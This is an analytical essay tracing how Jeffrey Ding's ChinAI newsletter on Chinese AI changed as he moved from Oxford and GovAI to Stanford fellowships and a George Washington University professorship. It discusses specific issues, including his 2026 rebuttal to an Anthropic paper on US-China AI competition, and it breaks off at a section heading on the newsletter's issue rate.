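# Jeffrey Ding's moves from Oxford to Stanford and George Washington University, and what they meant for the ChinAI newsletter

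## ChinAI while Ding was at Oxford, 2018 to 2020

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter about artificial intelligence in China. Its author, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, picks a Chinese article, report or blog post, translates it (or finds someone who will), and sends readers a summary with his comments and a link to the full translation. He started it in 2018 as a graduate student at Oxford, continued it through two fellowships at Stanford, and still publishes it as a professor at George Washington University. The Oxford years provide a baseline for judging whether those moves changed the newsletter, although it was already changing while he was at Oxford.

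### How it began

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three, when his parents came to the University of Iowa for graduate school. They made him attend Chinese school for three hours every weekend, and he later majored in Chinese at the same university before going to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. As Ding told it in early 2021 on a McKinsey Global Institute podcast, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, the newsletter came about almost by accident. He was taking a master's degree in international relations when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was looking for interns and listed Chinese as a "preferred" qualification. GovAI was a new research group at Oxford, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. Ding got an internship and began writing a report on China's AI development.

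While researching the report, Ding came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Chinese industry ministry. Few Western analysts had read it. Ding translated chapters and sections and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them, so he started a weekly email that grew into ChinAI. On the newsletter's archive page, Ding dates issue #10 to May 2018, so the first issue would have come out around March if the early ones were weekly.

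GovAI gave Ding his first readers and a reason to translate. But he wrote the newsletter under his own name and treated it as his own, which is presumably a large part of why he could keep it when he left.

### Who reads whom

Ding kept translating because he believed that Chinese AI researchers know far more about Western work than Western researchers know about Chinese work, since most of the former read English and hardly any of the latter read Chinese. In a review of the newsletter's first year, which the technology site TechNode republished in 2019, he wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western developments "within a day or two". His examples were any breakthrough by the AI companies DeepMind or OpenAI, an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and a policy report on malicious uses of AI. He attributed the speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology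 media, the same outlets from which he took many of his translations. Little was translated from Chinese into English. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) listed this asymmetry as the first of five lessons that Ding had drawn from a year of translating.

The second lesson, which follows from the first, is that Western observers overrate Chinese AI. Ding's best example is an essay by Li Guofei, an investor with sources inside Tencent. Li reported that the company's algorithms still produced a very imprecise picture of its users because each department treated its customer data as private property. He also found that few Tencent engineers worked full time on improving algorithms. English-language headlines of the period described China's technology giants as outspending Silicon Valley on AI. In an interview with Fortune (2019), Ding complained that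 people wrote about Chinese AI as if in a "vacuum". For instance, they reported that China led in AI patents and papers but omitted that researchers outside China cited the American ones more often.

Ding supported his argument with cases but gave no count of what goes untranslated in either direction. He also had a stake in the argument. In issue #61, *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?* (August 2019), he described translation of Chinese technology media as an enormous "information/knowledge arbitrage" on which ChinAI was built. Still, Li's essay is the right kind of evidence, because it was detailed and deflating, and anyone who read Chinese could have found it. A handful of such cases is enough to justify a newsletter, but perhaps not to show how lopsided the exchange is overall.

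### Inside an early issue

Ding wrote the 2018 issues to a template. Issue #14, *The Bostrom of China?*, for example, opens with "Welcome to the ChinAI Newsletter!" and describes its contents as Ding's "weekly translations of writings on AI policy and strategy from Chinese thinkers". Ding then asks readers who "think this stuff is cool" to share the subscription link, and he links to past issues. The standing affiliation line comes next and identifies him as a graduate student at Oxford and the China lead for the Governance of AI Program, as GovAI was then called.

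The feature translation takes up most of the issue. In #14 it is a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, on the risks of AI, including superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay along, so he asked a professor of political philosophy about him and quoted her answer, that Zhao was very influential in China. His summary runs through Zhao's four near-term worries:

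- a paradox about intelligent self-driving cars, which Zhao separates from the familiar trolley problem
- unemployment, where Zhao argues that Marx failed to foresee high technology
- people's growing alienation from one another
- AI weapons

Ding reports that Zhao regards superintelligence as an existential risk and would set conditions for its safety. Humanity would need practically unlimited energy, so that people and machines never had to compete for it. Designers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroys any system that tries to rewrite its own programming. Zhao also wants a new politics based on his idea of *tianxia*, or "all-under-heaven". Ding's summary takes a few short paragraphs, and the full translation is in a Google Doc where readers could add comments. At the end of the issue, he thanked those who had commented and said he hoped to build a community around the work.

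A short list of recommended links, mixed with Ding's own news, comes between the feature and that sign-off. He was about to speak at CogX, a technology festival in London, and invited readers to say hello. He had recently discovered the technology briefing of the Chinese magazine Caixin. He gave his Twitter handle and his Oxford college email address for feedback.

The subject of #14 suits Oxford. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher in the title, directed the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote the best-known book on superintelligence, and Ding assumed that his readers would get the reference. But ChinAI also covered subjects with little connection to superintelligence. Three issues earlier, in *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, Ding had translated pieces on a facial recognition company and a chip maker that were courting the region's security services.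 Issue #20, *The Acquisition of a Chinese AI Chip Startup*, covered the sale of the Chinese firm DeePhi to the American chip company Xilinx.

Ding's post at Oxford seems to have shaped what he recommended and whom he spoke to more than what he chose to translate, at least in the few issues cited here. In #11 he linked to a podcast with Allan Dafoe, GovAI's co-director. In #20 he sent readers to his own report on China's AI plans for background on the type of chip that Xilinx makes. The newsletter also fed his research, and he drew mainly on more than 70 issues of it for a 2019 talk in London at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement.

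Issue #20 is also typical of how Ding handled his sources. One of the two articles he translated there defends the Chinese government for allowing the DeePhi sale, on the grounds that DeePhi was one of many chip firms and that more specialised chips would eventually replace the kind it made. Ding summarised the case and then wrote that he was not sure he agreed. He also explained that a word in the second headline, which he had translated as DeePhi "selling its body", could equally mean prostituting itself. He found it striking that media in both languages treated a cross-border sale as a betrayal of the nation.

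### From "weekly" to "(sometimes) weekly"

The affiliation lines in #14 and #20 are identical. By #61, in August 2019, Ding had rewritten both the line and the description of the newsletter. He now described himself in the third person as a Rhodes Scholar, a PhD candidate in international relations, a researcher at GovAI and a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. He had also changed "writings on AI policy and strategy from Chinese thinkers" to the looser and broader "Chinese-language musings on AI and related topics", and the translations were now only "(sometimes) weekly".

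Ding stopped promising an issue every week about a year before he went to Stanford and three years before George Washington University hired him, so neither job can explain the change in wording. His Georgetown fellowship also gave him a post in Washington while he was still an Oxford student, and in 2019 he testified there before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. An interest in American policy in the later issues would not, by itself, show that his move to the city changed the newsletter.

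Other people were also doing more of the work by then. Ding and Ryan Soh, a stock market analyst and first-time contributor, translated the feature in #61, a Chinese newspaper commentary on a teacher put on a social credit blacklist for beating pupils with textbooks. Shazeda Ahmed and Jeremy Daum, two specialists on the social credit system, looked over the translations, and Ahmed also checked Ding's analysis. Ding told readers he was trying to find people to act as editors for each issue.

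Ding gave much, if not all, of the reason for the less regular schedule in November 2019, in issue #73, *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*. He wrote that he had struggled with severe neck pain the year before. He did not expect it ever to go away completely, but was grateful for the days when it did not "consume every waking moment". He had learned that he could not "churn out 10,000 word translations every week anymore" and had to rely on contributors. He counted a more balanced life among the benefits. This is his own account, written after the fact, but it fits what he had already done in #61 and makes his health a better explanation for the schedule than any employer.

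Ding opened issue #73 by marvelling at a "crazy-wonderful world" in which more than 100 people paid for a newsletter that anyone could read free, and told them that a good chunk of their money went to contributors. A month earlier, he had used jokes to try to attract his hundredth paying subscriber. The blog post *Meanwhile, in Chinese 5G and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reproduces the opening of issue #69, in which Ding offers to buy paying subscribers a drink during a trip to Washington and threatens to "aggressively ignore" everyone else's emails.

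He wrote just as informally about the material. Issue #73 featured an anonymous contributor's report on a Beijing AI conference, followed by Ding's own takeaways. The academy hosting the conference had taken credit for the world's largest object detection dataset. Ding looked up the paper behind the dataset, found that its supervising author worked for the company Megvii, and gave his "cynical take" that the academy's part was mostly public relations. He exempted the academy's work on AI ethics and safety from this criticism. In the same issue, he reminded readers that he was no great fan of the military-industrial complex, then recommended a US Defense Department advisory board's document on AI principles and disclosed that the board had interviewed him for it.

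By issue #73, Ding had moved the affiliation line from the top to the bottom, with the wording unchanged, and had replaced his college email address with a Gmail account in the newsletter's name. Issue #94, *Cloudwalk*, from May 2020, no longer used the old welcome either. It began "Greetings from a land that is always in the process of becoming…", an early version of the "Greetings from a world where…" that still opened most issues in 2026. A reader who skipped the small print at the end of #94 could have missed that Ding was at Oxford.

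### The end of the Oxford posts

Ding's departure from Oxford has no single date. In a June 2020 CV, he wrote that his research post at GovAI had ended in January 2020, but in ChinAI #94, in May 2020, he still called himself a researcher there. Rui Ma, a co-host of the podcast Tech Buzz China, introduced him as GovAI's China lead in *China AI with Jeff Ding* in June 2020. Patterson (2020), a student journalist, did the same in *Jeffrey Ding on Examining AI Development Between the United States and China*, an interview held on 14 September.

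The September introduction is weak evidence that Ding still held the post. He supplied the biography himself, and it matches almost word for word the one that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used for his 2019 testimony, including the list of news outlets that had cited him, so he probably reused an old text. The line in #94 is stronger evidence because he revised it at some point after November 2019, removing the Rhodes Scholarship and the Georgetown fellowship but keeping GovAI. A paid post may have ended in January while a looser association continued, which would reconcile the CV with the newsletter, but that is a guess.

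It is also unclear when Ding's Georgetown fellowship ended. His CSET profile page, *Jeff Ding*, lists him among the centre's alumni without giving years. He mentioned the fellowship in November 2019 but had stopped doing so by May 2020, so it most likely ended in between.

Ding's doctorate was his longest-lasting tie to Oxford. He received it in 2021, according to *Jeffrey Ding*, his page at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). By then he had begun his first Stanford fellowship, so for part of 2020 and 2021 he was both a Stanford fellow and an Oxford PhD student.

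## The Stanford fellowships, 2020 to 2022

Ding held two consecutive one-year fellowships at CISAC. His CVs list a predoctoral fellowship for 2020–2021 and a postdoctoral one for 2021–2022, both held jointly with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Short biographies tend to leave out the first. The one that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published in February 2023 gives his previous job only as postdoctoral fellow at CISAC, as does CISAC's own page about him. These biographies are accurate, but a reader would naturally conclude that Ding finished at Oxford before going to Stanford, when the two overlapped.

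### What the fellowships were for

CISAC is a research centre on international security, and HAI supports research on AI across the university. Stanford HAI (2022) said its fellowships were meant to encourage interdisciplinary research and new collaborations, and to build a larger community of scholars. It shared many of the fellowships with other parts of Stanford, including CISAC. The two predoctoral fellows who joined HAI and CISAC in September 2022, just after Ding's time, were writing dissertations for Cornell and American University. One was studying how AI, robotics and cyber technologies spread between states, and the other was studying the history of AI in American military command. Stanford probably supported Ding in much the same way, while he finished a thesis that another university would examine.

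His thesis was about how past technological revolutions affected the rise and fall of great powers, and what that implies for competition between the United States and China. He was also writing papers on how states should identify strategic technologies, how to assess a country's scientific capabilities, and how states cooperate on nuclear safety. In a biography for Stanford's course catalogue, written when he was already a postdoctoral fellow, he still called the main project his dissertation. On CISAC's later page, the project is a book. He seems to have spent both years on much the same research.

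CISAC's page does not mention ChinAI. Ding's research and his newsletter shared a subject, but there is no sign that Stanford paid him to write the newsletter.

### At Stanford, from Iowa City

In early 2021, Ding told a McKinsey Global Institute interviewer that he was at his parents' home in Iowa City, "remotely doing this fellowship at Stanford". He gave no reason, but the pandemic is the obvious one.

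So for at least part of the first fellowship, Ding had not moved to California, and living there could not have altered the newsletter. He was not meeting Silicon Valley engineers or CISAC's nuclear specialists in person. The job could still have influenced him through Stanford's online seminars, its money or the time it gave him to write.

ChinAI is also easy to produce from different places. Ding found many of his articles on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, which he could read as easily in Iowa as in Oxford. In an issue he wrote before the fellowship, he suggested testing whether someone really knows a Chinese topic by asking them to name five WeChat accounts on it that they follow regularly.

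It is less clear where he lived during the second fellowship. He gave a seminar at HAI before early 2022, but he could have done that online too.

### What he told readers

Ding was slow to add Stanford to the affiliation line. In issue #126, *Alibaba's AI Lab Fizzles Out* (January 2021), he still described himself as an Oxford PhD candidate and a GovAI researcher, in the same words he had used the previous May. The Stanford fellowship first appears in issue #144, *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* (June 2021), near the end of the academic year it covered. There he called himself a predoctoral fellow at CISAC, sponsored by HAI, and no longer mentioned GovAI. He used the same wording that summer in issue #148, *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*.

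In issue #157, *Resistance in an Algorithmic Society*, from about September 2021, Ding's description of himself no longer mentioned Stanford and returned to the old Oxford wording. By early 2022, in issue #172, *Debunking AI Salary Myths*, he described himself as a postdoctoral fellow at CISAC, and he kept that description through the spring.

The line at the bottom of #157 matches the old Oxford wording exactly, so Ding more likely copied an old issue and forgot to update the line than chose to list Oxford again because he was between fellowships. Either way, the line is a poor guide to when he changed jobs. It shows only that he first added Stanford between January and June 2021, and the postdoctoral title between September 2021 and early 2022. His CVs are better evidence for the posts. A similar oversight may explain why he was still listing GovAI in May 2020.

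Ding did not announce either fellowship in these issues or in the two from spring 2022 discussed below, though he may have done so in the autumn of 2020, when the first one began. He advertised his first journal article in the subtitle of #144 but mentioned Stanford only at the end of the issue.

### From "Welcome" to "Greetings"

The most visible change in the newsletter's style came before Stanford. Ding dropped "Welcome to the ChinAI Newsletter!" between ChinAI #73, in November 2019, and ChinAI #94, in May 2020, and the fellowship began later that year. By January 2021 he had settled on the exact wording "Greetings from a world where…", a smaller change that may have come before or after the fellowship began.

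Ding finished the new greeting differently in each issue, rarely with anything about AI. In #126, he described a world where "ideology is an imaginary relationship to a real situation". In #144, it was one where everyone votes five times a day to get the baseball player Shohei Ohtani into the All-Star game. He used a Chinese proverb about a wily hare with three burrows in #157, and a few months later complained that his chess opening was going badly. The newsletter was more playful in 2021 than in 2018, but Ding had already been joking with subscribers in 2019.

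### Answering Bob Work

Issue #144 best shows how Ding argued during the Stanford years. At an event that April, Bob Work, formerly the Pentagon's second-ranking official and vice chair of a US commission on AI and national security, had compared Chinese and American attitudes to AI. Work said he had not been to China, but that "everyone who goes talks about the optimism Chinese citizens have". He suggested that Americans were more fearful because films, television and books had conditioned them to be.

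Ding began with evidence that supported Work. The 2019 World Risk Poll, which covered more than 142 countries and included over 3,700 face-to-face interviews in China, found that only 9% of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines to do mostly harm over the next twenty years. Ding then raised two problems with the figure. The pollsters had left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which hold about 5% of China's population. Also, about 20% of Chinese respondents but very few Americans had answered "don't know", which makes the two countries hard to compare.

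The first problem has little effect on the national figure. Even if everyone in Xinjiang and Tibet expected mostly harm, the Chinese total would rise only to about 14%. The second is more serious, because the total would be 29% if everyone who answered "don't know" were privately pessimistic.

Ding also cited two surveys that point the other way. In one, by Gallup and Northeastern University, 77% of Americans were positive about AI's effect on life and work over the next ten years. In the other, 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. Neither survey's question matches the World Risk Poll's, and facial recognition is only one use of AI, so the surveys do not show that Americans are more optimistic about AI than Chinese people. Ding wrote that he did not know which public was more optimistic, and that sweeping claims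 need more careful evidence than Work had offered.

He was less restrained about Work himself, suggesting that someone who had never been to China ("purely a hypothetical") might try reading English translations of what Chinese people write about AI.

Ding then featured a translation of jokes about AI failures by a humour blogger with more than 30 million followers on Weibo, the Chinese social network. In one picture, a street display meant to shame jaywalkers has identified a face in a bus advertisement as a suspected lawbreaker. In another, a school's facial recognition system has labelled a dog a "stranger". The blogger's title plays on the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", which shares a character with a phrase for intellectual disability. Ding told readers that he had struggled to translate the title. He rejected "artificial unintelligence" because he worried that it would equate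 disability with stupidity, and chose "artificial challenged intelligence" instead.

Ding had already been arguing with American views of China for years. In 2019 he used issue #49 to criticise reports on links between Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and the Chinese military. In #94, he published a reply from Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, to his thoughts on US-China relations and asked other readers to send theirs, especially if they disagreed with him. The fellowship may have made him more attentive to what people such as former Pentagon officials were saying, and a fellow at a security centre has good reason to answer them.

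His harshest political comment in these issues concerns the China Initiative, a US government campaign against Chinese economic espionage. After reading an investigation by MIT Technology Review, he wrote in #148 that the campaign was a greater long-term threat to America's future than the espionage. In #157 he called it "botched" and highlighted a finding that the Justice Department had issued press releases about 80% of Asian defendants charged with economic espionage but only 51% of Western ones. These remarks are blunter than anything quoted from him in 2018, but perhaps no blunter than his 2019 comments on the military-industrial complex.

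The journal article advertised in #144 also originated in Oxford. Ding wrote "The Logic of Strategic Assets" with Allan Dafoe of GovAI, and *Security Studies* published it that June. In it, they examine how national leaders should decide which technologies are "strategic". Ding mentioned the article briefly, postponed a fuller explanation and cut his usual four recommended links to one because the issue was already full.

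### Two ordinary issues

Issue #172, from early 2022, was more typical of ChinAI than a reply to a former official. It summarises an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu on falling AI salaries. Pay was still rising fast in autonomous driving, but it had levelled off or fallen in fields such as voice and text recognition. The article attributed this partly to universities and vocational colleges rushing to train more people. In 2016, leading computer vision start-ups had offered experts 3 million yuan a year. By 2022, according to the article, companies were competing hard for semiconductor graduates, even from second-rate universities. Ding added little opinion beyond a guess that the author's pen name referred to a Japanese American singer.

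Apart from the affiliation line, Stanford comes up only in the recommended links, where Ding praised an essay that Ryan Cunningham, another newsletter writer, had built on his HAI seminar. Ding's Oxford connections had also appeared there, and they still did after he became a fellow elsewhere. In #157 he recommended a new technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute.

Ding includes more of his own commentary in issue #183, *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities* (spring 2022). Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had reportedly stopped taking interns from universities on American restriction lists. Ding said he could not work out which universities the policy covered or when it had begun. He noted that the US government appeared to have put two of them on one list in April 2020 and removed them that October, and he offered three possible explanations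 for the confusion, starting with the possibility that he had misread something. He was sure that Tongji University should never have been listed, and compared listing it to treating every student at Johns Hopkins or Caltech as part of the American military effort.

He also admitted that the article was a second choice. As a postdoctoral fellow, he was still scanning Chinese media himself each week, and he had gone back to this article because nothing he found that week was quite right. He linked to a few of the rejected pieces anyway and told readers to put them through Google Translate.

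### "Slow news" and the single voice

In spring 2022 Ding marked the newsletter's fourth anniversary with issue #184, *Year 4 of ChinAI*. ChinAI had just passed 10,000 subscribers, and he was pleased but uneasy. He knew that he tended to "harp on the need for 'slow news'" and on "unsexy" subjects that would never attract a large audience.

Ding was literally slow to cover some topics. The jokes in #144 were five months old when he translated them. #148 was about the AI wolf, a badly designed game character that learned to kill itself instead of chasing sheep, and he had first mentioned it in an issue that March. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that he first used the word "unsexy" about AI when he translated an article on making knives, which described how computer vision could spot defects on a production line. Leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1%, compared with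 as little as 0.2% or 0.3% for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland. That translation was issue #58, from his Oxford years, so his taste for unsexy topics predates Stanford.

His favourite issues of the year also had little to do with the rise and fall of great powers. He listed four in #184: the jokes about AI failures, the wolf, a white paper on computing power, and the story in #157 of an online group trying to escape from algorithms. The feature in #184 was about programmers whom big technology companies consider old at 35. Colleagues tease them that it is time to drive for Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company.

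Ding was uneasy about what would happen if ChinAI kept growing. He wanted a variety of views on Chinese AI, and believed that newsletters with "a singular (often male) voice can be detrimental if they get too big". He had been thinking about a similar question for over a year. In #126 he recommended a New Yorker article on whether Substack, the platform that publishes ChinAI, was a good future for the media, and said he was still "grappling with" it a week after reading.

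This was a fair worry about his own newsletter. Ding had looked for outside editors in 2019, but in the seven issues from 2021 and 2022 discussed here, he thanks only Zixian Ma for working on a translation before publication, for help with the technical passages in #148. In #126 he credited a reader, Giuseppe Baldini, with finding mistakes that he corrected after publication. None of the seven includes a reader's rebuttal of the kind he had asked for in May 2020. He published nearly sixty issues in those two years and thanked his contributors as a group in #184, so other issues may have involved more people. He offered no remedy that spring, but asked what a newsletter is for and hoped to have a better answer by ChinAI's fifth birthday.

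## The George Washington University professorship, from 2022

Ding became an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University in 2022. He listed the post in his July 2022 CV, and he called himself "incoming" in his biography for Stanford's course catalogue. The university's Elliott School of International Affairs gives his full title as Assistant Professor of Political Science and International Affairs.

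### What the job demands

Assistant professors at American research universities have to teach as well as do research, and they usually come up for tenure, a permanent appointment, in about their sixth year. The decision depends largely on peer-reviewed articles and books, and those who are denied it normally have to leave. A newsletter of translations probably counts for little, even if many policymakers read it. ChinAI therefore leaves Ding less time for the work that will decide whether he keeps his job.

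The conflict is probably milder for him than for most newsletter writers. He teaches one course on emerging technology, AI and international politics and another on the politics of China's innovation system, so articles he translates for ChinAI could also be useful in class. Unlike CISAC, the Elliott School mentions the newsletter in his official biography, describing it as "weekly" without Ding's own qualifier, "(sometimes)".

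Ding was still an assistant professor in mid-2026. *Power Ploy* (Hatcher, 2026) gave him that title when announcing a lecture at Ohio Wesleyan University in March, and Ding still used it that summer in issue #365, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. On the usual schedule, he would not face a tenure decision until about 2027 or 2028. Some people are promoted earlier, and since promotions tend to take effect at the start of an academic year, his title that summer does not rule out a promotion in the autumn.

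### The new affiliation line

Ding still described himself as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow in a mid-2022 issue, where he also told readers about GovAI fellowships with a 1 August application deadline. By issue #235, *GPT Medicine Beyond Imagination* (2023), he was "an Assistant Professor of Political Science at George Washington University". He changed this description during the roughly fifty issues in between, but it is unclear exactly when, or whether he told readers about the new job. The date of the change would not be good evidence of when he started, because he had been months late in adding Stanford.

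In the new line, Ding names one employer and no sponsor, and he was still using the same words in May 2026. He also kept his Oxford-era description of ChinAI in the sentence before it.

### The book

Ding turned his Oxford thesis into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Princeton University Press published in 2024. He argues that spreading a general-purpose technology such as electricity through the whole economy, which usually takes decades, does more to give a country a lasting economic lead than inventing it first. For AI, this means that a country's lead depends more on how many of its ordinary businesses can use the technology well than on whether it has the best model. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Wang (2025) interviewed him about this argument that April.

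Ding referred to his research in ChinAI several times. In March 2024, he put the title of a related journal article, "The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership", in the heading of the newsletter's sixth-anniversary issue. It is less clear how he announced the book itself, but in December 2025 he ended issue #338 with a link to an event about it at DSET, a Taiwanese think tank. A month later, in an issue on Chinese companies' AI safety commitments, he linked to another of his papers, on "reputation collectives".

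These are brief mentions, much like the one he gave his first journal article in 2021. The book probably has more influence on what Ding looks for in the articles he translates. Issue #348, *China's Compute Year in Review* (2026), from February or early March, is a good example. Its feature article, by Yilun Liu of the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reviews a year in China's computing industry. Ding reminded readers of the many reports in early 2025 that hospitals, local governments and the military in China were adopting models from the AI company DeepSeek, and wrote that few people had asked how.

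The "all-in-one machine" was hardware that vendors sold with a DeepSeek model already installed. According to Leiphone, the craze was over in four months. Some machines ran only distilled models, which are smaller and weaker than the originals. Their owners struggled to update the software without buying new hardware, and many had bought the machines mainly for good publicity. Others gave up when they found they lacked the skills to maintain the system.

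Ding described these as problems with the machines "as diffusion engines", using the language of his book. He didn't mention the book or argue its thesis at length, but the article he chose comes close to illustrating it. Chinese organisations in the article had easy access to a good model and still could not make much use of it.

### Back to "China's Palantir"

Ding also returned to an earlier subject in issue #352, *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?*, published on 23 March 2026. In issue #10, in May 2018, he had written about MiningLamp, a Chinese start-up that sold to police departments and was known as "China's Palantir", after the American data analysis company. For issue #352, he translated a long Leiphone essay on why Chinese companies, including MiningLamp, were still trying to copy Palantir. He judged that the gap with Palantir was still "very very wide".

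Much of the essay is about how Palantir sends engineers to work inside a customer's organisation, then builds what they learn about the customer's needs into a standard product. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for this. One industry veteran told Leiphone that no Chinese company would sign a billion-dollar contract for what was mostly consulting and installation. MiningLamp's engineers also have to spend their first day with a client working out how its old systems were built, because Chinese companies' data is less standardised than Western companies'.

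Ding added that because China has an official strategy of "military-civil fusion", people assume companies like MiningLamp work seamlessly with the Chinese military, which he wrote was "just not the case". His evidence was a MiningLamp vice president's statement that Palantir's staff serve as commissioned officers in the US military and that this was almost unimaginable in China. That is one executive's view, and he has an obvious interest in explaining why his company has not become Palantir. A reader asked in the comments whether MiningLamp's police work might be a good enough substitute for military access, a fair question given the subject of #10.

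There were no recommended links that week. Ding blamed March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, in which Iowa had reached the last sixteen.

### Arguing with Anthropic

Issue #360, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (May 2026), contains no translation. In it, Ding replies to *2028* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's announcement of the paper said that AI would soon make it possible to repress people on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power between countries. It concluded that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China and had only a limited time to shape the competition. The paper describes two versions of 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China is level with it. Anthropic wanted to do more to keep restricted chips from Chinese labs.

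Ding began with his religious history. He had been an evangelical Christian at the University of Iowa, where he led prayer meetings, and now goes to a Lutheran church with his wife. He wrote that this had left him sensitive to dogmatism, and he found plenty of it in Anthropic's paper. He listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded.

His best argument is about speed. Anthropic expected a government to get a new military capability into the field in "weeks, not years". Ding replied that in his book he had found slow diffusion across more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI also takes a decade or more to affect national power, it matters more that restricting chip exports may push China to develop its own advanced chips. He also doubted that China would be better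 at putting AI to use, since its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. In a forthcoming article in *Security Studies*, he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between industry and the military. He had made the same point in #352, where he supported it with a quotation from an executive.

Ding is less convincing on when powerful AI will arrive. He compared it to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, "always two years away from being two years away", and asked why Anthropic's date had slipped from 2026 to 2028. But the earlier forecast, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in January 2025, was for 2026 or 2027, and most of that period was still to come when Ding wrote. His argument about diffusion does not depend on this comparison, since adoption could be slow even if the technology arrived on time.

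A reader who liked the book objected that Ding was not taking seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself and so advance very quickly. Ding did discuss this, using an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents. He reasoned that a whole economy would need far longer to make such changes. That seems right for the kind of AI those engineers used, but it doesn't answer the reader, who was asking about systems good enough to do much of the reorganising themselves.

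Ding's work as a professor is most visible near the end of the issue. He had just graded 47 research papers, and his most common advice to students was to consider how someone with an opposing view would answer their question. He thought Anthropic had failed to do this. He only partly followed the advice himself. In one footnote, he accepted that there was "some validity" to Anthropic's claim that the Chinese government would get first access to a Chinese model as good at hacking as the company's Mythos. In another, he said researchers should explore further how a close race affects AI safety. But in the main text he compared Anthropic to religious fanatics and signed off as a "nonbeliever".

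### More argument than before?

Ding was arguing in his own name before he joined George Washington. He criticised reports on Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 2019 and answered a former Pentagon official at length in #144, when he was at Stanford. But he still built #144 around a translation and relied on other people's surveys to answer the official, whereas in #360 he could cite his own book and articles. This greater authority is probably the clearest change in his voice, and it comes from research he began at Oxford.

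Issue #360 is also unusual for 2026. Judging by their titles and the documents they link to, it is the only one of the twelve issues on the newsletter's archive page from March to early June that is mainly an attack on someone else's position. Most of the others are translations or round-ups of Chinese articles. In #357, for instance, Ding translated a lecturer's account of teaching under surveillance cameras.

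Ding speaks mainly for himself in one other issue of the twelve. On 6 April he marked the newsletter's eighth anniversary with #353, *Year 8 of ChinAI*, which he described as eight things he had learned about China's AI ecosystem over the past year. He had similarly drawn five lessons from his first year, but he did not use this format for the fourth anniversary, in #184, so the anniversary issues do not show a steady move from translation towards opinion.

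Readers may prefer Ding's opinions to his translations. About a week after publication, issue #360 had 68 likes, while none of the other eleven issues had more than 28. People may have shared it because it criticized Anthropic, a famous company. Still, a writer who wanted a bigger audience would take those numbers as a reason to translate less and argue more. Ding instead went back to writing about China's computing industry the following week.

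### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during Ding's first term at George Washington. The subject of his newsletter was therefore changing at almost the same time as his job, so we cannot separate the effects of the two by simply comparing issues from before and after 2022.

Issue #235 shows how much ChinAI's subject changed, for reasons unrelated to Ding's becoming a professor. The feature, from Huxiu, is about medical AI in China after ChatGPT. By Huxiu's count, Chinese groups had produced at least 18 large medical models. In a trial that May, seven experts had scored one of them, MedGPT, 0.3 points below doctors from top hospitals. Ding compared this with articles he had translated in November 2021, when people were excited about systems that read medical scans. An Alibaba vice president had said then that AI would take over half of doctors' workload within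 ten years. Less than two years later, the new article used the term "medical imaging" only once. Ding called covering the field "a humbling thing".

DeepSeek had a similar effect. Ding named the company in the title of issue #296 on 20 January 2025, the day it released R1, the model that made it famous outside China. In spring 2026 he devoted two issues in four weeks to DeepSeek. He would presumably have covered the company whichever university he worked at.

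The boom also gave him more people to argue with. By 2026 Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable private companies, was publishing its own views on geopolitics. Ding had already written a rebuttal in January 2025 to an essay by Amodei. In ChinAI #360 he complained that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic now worked there or hoped to. His university salary leaves him freer to criticise the company than they are, but his fellowships at Stanford also gave him that freedom.

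The number of issues about universities may be the best evidence that the job itself affected the newsletter. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Ding's features covered Chinese universities' place in computer science rankings, AI PhD graduates who could not find work, a university that was using AI to change its humanities courses, and the lecturer under surveillance. He also recommended articles on the fall in new international students in the United States and on Purdue University effectively barring graduate students from China. A professor would be likely to notice such stories, but they were also major news for anyone interested in where AI researchers train and work. Ding had also written about American restrictions on Chinese universities in #183, before he took the job.

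## How often ChinAI appeared, who read it and how it was sustained

Ding might have published ChinAI less often after 2022, because a professor hoping for tenure has good reasons to spend less time on a newsletter. He numbers the issues, so this is easy to check. The issue rate is the difference between two issues' numbers divided by the number of weeks between their dates. A rate of 1 means an average of one issue a week.

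### The issue rate

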